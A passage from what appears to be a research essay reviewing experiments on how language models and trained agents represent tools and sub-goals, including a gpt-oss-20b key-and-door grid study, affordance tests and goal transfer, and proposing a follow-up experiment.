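Other experiments make it less certain that models use such structure well. In *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues mixed walks from two different graphs in one prompt and found that the activations represented both graphs, in perpendicular subspaces. Their interventions suggest that the model infers the structure and copies recent transitions at the same time. According to *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), a model can represent a graph from its prompt but fail to use that representation when a later question requires it.

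Rewards may not shape these maps, even in networks trained to navigate. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) found that transformers trained on navigation tasks formed maps resembling predictions of future states, although their training did not require this. The maps were much the same with and without a reward. An agent might learn from them that two corridors lead to the same room, but not that the room is worth reaching.

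### A key with no door

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared a useful object with a useless one of the same name. They had gpt-oss-20b navigate grids shown as text, much as in the study of the belief–action gap. The model had to reach the goal in as few moves as possible.

On grids with only walls, the model's moves became less efficient as the grids grew and the walls became denser. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just favouring certain directions.

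The researchers then added a key. In some grids, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the model had to collect the key first. In others, they removed the door, which left the key with no use. With 100 runs of each kind, the results were:

| | Locked door | No door |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 100% | 98.9% |
| Moves that were optimal | 98.7% | 97.2% |
| Picked up the key | 100% | 17% |

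When the door was missing, 75% of the non-optimal moves went towards the key.

The key has the same name and symbol in both kinds of grid, so a model that went only by closeness in meaning would fetch it equally often in both. The drop from 100% to 17% shows that the model's behaviour depends mostly on whether the key is useful. A useless key still attracts the model somewhat, and Arghal and colleagues suggest that this is because it learned in training to associate keys in games with progress.

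This explanation is plausible, but there are others. The prompt for these grids explained at length how keys and doors work, and stressed that the model must pick up the key before it can open a door. After reading this, a model might fetch a key because the instructions made it prominent, or because it misapplied them, even if it had no prior association between keys and progress. The model may also have misread some grids and acted as if there were a door.

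The 75% figure also needs a baseline. Only about 3% of moves were non-optimal, so the figure is based on a small number of mistakes. On an open grid, about half of all directions lead towards any object. If the key was away from the shortest route, more than half of the moves off that route would lead towards it, even if the key had no effect on the model's choices. Some pickups could also have been accidental, because the model collects a key automatically when it enters the key's square.

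In a further test, the grid had two equally short routes to the goal, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. We might expect about 50% if it had no preference between the routes, but it could have favoured that route for reasons other than the key, and the published results don't include how often it took the same route when the key was absent. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it. With about a hundred runs of each, that difference could be due to chance.

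Changing the name and the function separately would help distinguish these explanations. If the object that opens doors were called a "pebble" and the object called a "key" did nothing, a model influenced by associations should still sometimes fetch the key. A model influenced by the instructions should tend to fetch the pebble instead, even when there is no door. The researchers could also leave out the explanation of keys when there is no door.

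### What the probes found

Arghal and colleagues also trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. Given an activation and the coordinates of one square, each probe predicted what was in that square. A probe with a hidden layer was right about 70% of the time and usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. A linear probe was only 39.1% accurate on grids where the probe with a hidden layer was 75.7% accurate.

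The linear probe had little chance of succeeding however the model represents the grid, so its failure does little to support the researchers' view that the representation is non-linear. The probe adds a score from the activation to a score from the coordinates, so the activation raises or lowers the score of every square by the same amount. Even if the activation contained the model's exact position as two plain numbers, the probe couldn't use them to pick out the right square.

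The model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed grid 82.5% of the time. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% would have been right on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many mistakes come from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This may be true, but two of the four directions are often equally good, so an inaccurate reconstruction would make some wrong moves look right by chance. The model's moves were also optimal more often on the real grid, at about 87%.

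Other probes predicted the model's next move correctly 41.5% of the time before it reasoned and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. They also did better than guessing on sequences of several moves, although routes often continue in a straight line, which makes these sequences easier to predict. Information about the grid as a whole, by contrast, became harder to read after the model reasoned.

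Attempts to change the model's moves were less encouraging. Copying one layer's activations from a run with a different start or goal never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Copying every layer's activations for the grid did change it, but that is close to giving the model a different grid, so it doesn't show which representation controls the choice.

The probes had labels for walls, open squares, the agent and the goal, but not for the key. The study therefore can't show whether the model represents keys similarly to goals, which would be the most natural way for an association between keys and progress to affect its moves.

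### Choosing a saucepan over a screwdriver

Psychologists have tested more directly whether models choose objects that are useful for a task over objects that are only associated with it. In 2023, language models often failed such tests. In *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), for example, models chose a coffee lid rather than a plant pot to hold hot coffee.

Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, wrote 20 new questions of this kind. One asked how to hammer in a nail without a hammer. Two of the four options were associated with hammers but unsuitable (a screwdriver and a saw), one was unrelated but suitable (a saucepan), and one was neither. In a harder version, there were nine options, four of them associated and unsuitable. The average scores were:

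| | Four options | Nine options |
|---|---|---|
| People | 88.2% | 79.1% |
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 71.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.3% | 65.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.0% | 32.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.7% | 35.3% |
| Guessing | 25% | 11% |

A model that chose the object closest in meaning to the missing tool would score near zero, so even the weakest of these models used something besides association. GPT-4o's score rose to 86.0% on the four-option version when the prompt told it to evaluate each object separately before choosing. These models are now old, and current ones would probably do better.

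The models' mistakes suggest that closeness in meaning can compete with function when a model chooses a tool. Asked how to sweep a floor without a broom, GPT-3.5 never chose the wig, explaining that a wig is not a cleaning tool. GPT-4o always chose it because the hair could work like bristles. Both models did badly when asked to cut a cucumber into cubes without a knife. They tended to choose a peeler, while 80% of people chose a ruler.

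These results count against Premise 4. However, the questions were designed to separate meaning from use, so they can't show how often the two go together in ordinary life. The better models succeed by overriding closeness in meaning. They can evidently recognise that a saucepan and a hammer serve the same purpose. But the experiment measured only the models' answers, so it doesn't show whether they represented the two objects similarly or worked out each object's use separately.

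### Transfer between goals

If the argument is right, training an agent to pursue one sub-goal should also make it pursue other sub-goals, in proportion to how similar their representations are to that of the first. This is a more specific prediction than that the agent will make correct choices.

The closest test so far used small maze-solving agents. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then trained some of them on a second object. They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which it reached first, using 276 pairs of objects. Most of these objects had never been the agent's goal.

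The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. When the researchers gave each object a score based on some of an agent's choices, the scores predicted which object the agent would favour in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Agents also generalised from shape more than colour, so an agent trained on a red cross would tend to prefer a blue cross to a red diamond.

To explain this, Brown and Young model an object's value as a sum over its features. Training on one goal then raises the value of another object in proportion to

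similarity = sum over shared features of (salience of the feature)²

In this simplified form of their equation, if shape has a salience of 2 and colour a salience of 1, a red cross has a similarity of 4 + 1 = 5 with itself, 4 with a blue cross and 1 with a red diamond. Training on the red cross would give the blue cross 80% of the red cross's value and the red diamond 20%. In the full model, training on one feature can also affect the value of a different one.

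The researchers fitted one set of similarities to all the agents. Similarities fitted only to agents trained in one stage also predicted the preferences of agents trained in two, better than the alternatives they tried. Agents often kept values from the first stage after the second. When the two stages' goals had the same shape, the agent valued that shape more but learned less about the new colour, presumably because the shape was already enough to find the goal.

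This pattern of transfer fits the argument's prediction, but the researchers inferred the similarities from the agents' choices and didn't measure them in the activations. The objects were also final goals rather than steps towards something else, and reaching a blue cross didn't help bring about the outcome the agent had trained on. The agents pursued similar-looking objects whether or not they were useful, much as an agent trained to fetch keys might collect toy keys.

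Studies of language models have tested parts of the prediction. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compared vectors extracted from a model's activations on various tasks, such as translating a French word and writing it in capitals. Similarities between these vectors predicted how a model's accuracy on a held-out task would change during training. The predictions accounted for 67% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. Models thus tend to learn similar tasks together, but this could be because the same training text teaches both, even if learning one doesn't help with the other.

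*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) trained models on one task and tested them on another. Across 24 pairs of tasks, models lost more of their ability on the second task when both tasks depended on more of the same components. Freezing the shared components during training prevented part of the loss. Training on one task therefore affected the other through the components they shared, but here the effects were harmful. An agent that uses the same components for keys and keycards might get worse at handling keycards after training on keys.

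Transfer can help robots when their representations are trained to reflect where states lead. In *Temporal Representation Alignment*, Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used demonstrations of short tasks to train a robot to represent each state similarly to the states that followed it. The robot then had to combine the short tasks into longer ones, such as putting all the food on a table into a bowl. The added training improved performance by more than 40% across 13 tasks. It helped the robot link consecutive steps, as the successor representation links the key and the open door. This result doesn't show whether the training would also help a robot replace one step with an alternative.

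*BeJEPA* (2026) trains a simulated humanoid with a reward that increases as the representation of its current state gets closer to that of a target state. If such a system's representations of holding a toy key and holding a real one were close together, holding the toy would earn nearly the full reward for holding the real key.

### An experiment for language models

No published study seems to have measured transfer between a language model's sub-goals as a function of the distance between their representations. Such a study could use a text game with locked doors and four kinds of object:

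| | Opens the door | Doesn't open the door |
|---|---|---|
| Close to "key" in meaning | Keycard | Toy key |
| Far from "key" in meaning | Crowbar | Spoon |

It could run as follows:

1. Before any training, record the model's activations when it is about to fetch each object, subtract their average and calculate the cosine similarities with fetching a key. Also record how often the model already fetches each object.
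2. Train the model to fetch keys when the door is locked and ignore them when it is open. Leave the other objects out of the training.
3. Offer the other objects without a key, and measure how much more often the model fetches each one than it did before.
4. Repeat the experiment in a version of the game where toy keys open doors and crowbars don't, and the model has seen this in the prompt. The words stay the same, so any change in what transfers must come from their use.

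If transfer follows meaning, training on keys should make the network fetch keycards and toy keys more often in both versions. If it follows use, the network should fetch keycards and crowbars more often in the first version, and keycards and toy keys in the second. The activations would show whether the crowbar's representation moves closer to the key's when the crowbar becomes useful. It would also be good to add a tool that jams the lock, because it is close to a key in subject but has the opposite effect.

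A capable model might already fetch a crowbar every time before the training, which would leave no room for improvement. Invented objects with invented uses would avoid this problem, as long as some of their descriptions resembled those of keys and others didn't.

Similarity could still predict transfer without causing it. To check, the researchers could remove the component shared by fetching a key and fetching a keycard while they train the model, and compare this with removing an equally active but unrelated component. The model would still have to learn to fetch keys, or the experiment would have the same weakness as the one that removed the persona directions. If the model learned to fetch keys as well as before but no longer applied this to keycards, the shared component would be the likely cause of the transfer.

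The researchers should run the tests both with and without written reasoning. A model that fetches the crowbar only after writing that the crowbar could force the door has worked out its use in words. If the model also fetches the crowbar without writing anything, but no longer does so when the researchers remove what the crowbar's representation shares with the key's, it is probably using that similarity to choose the crowbar.
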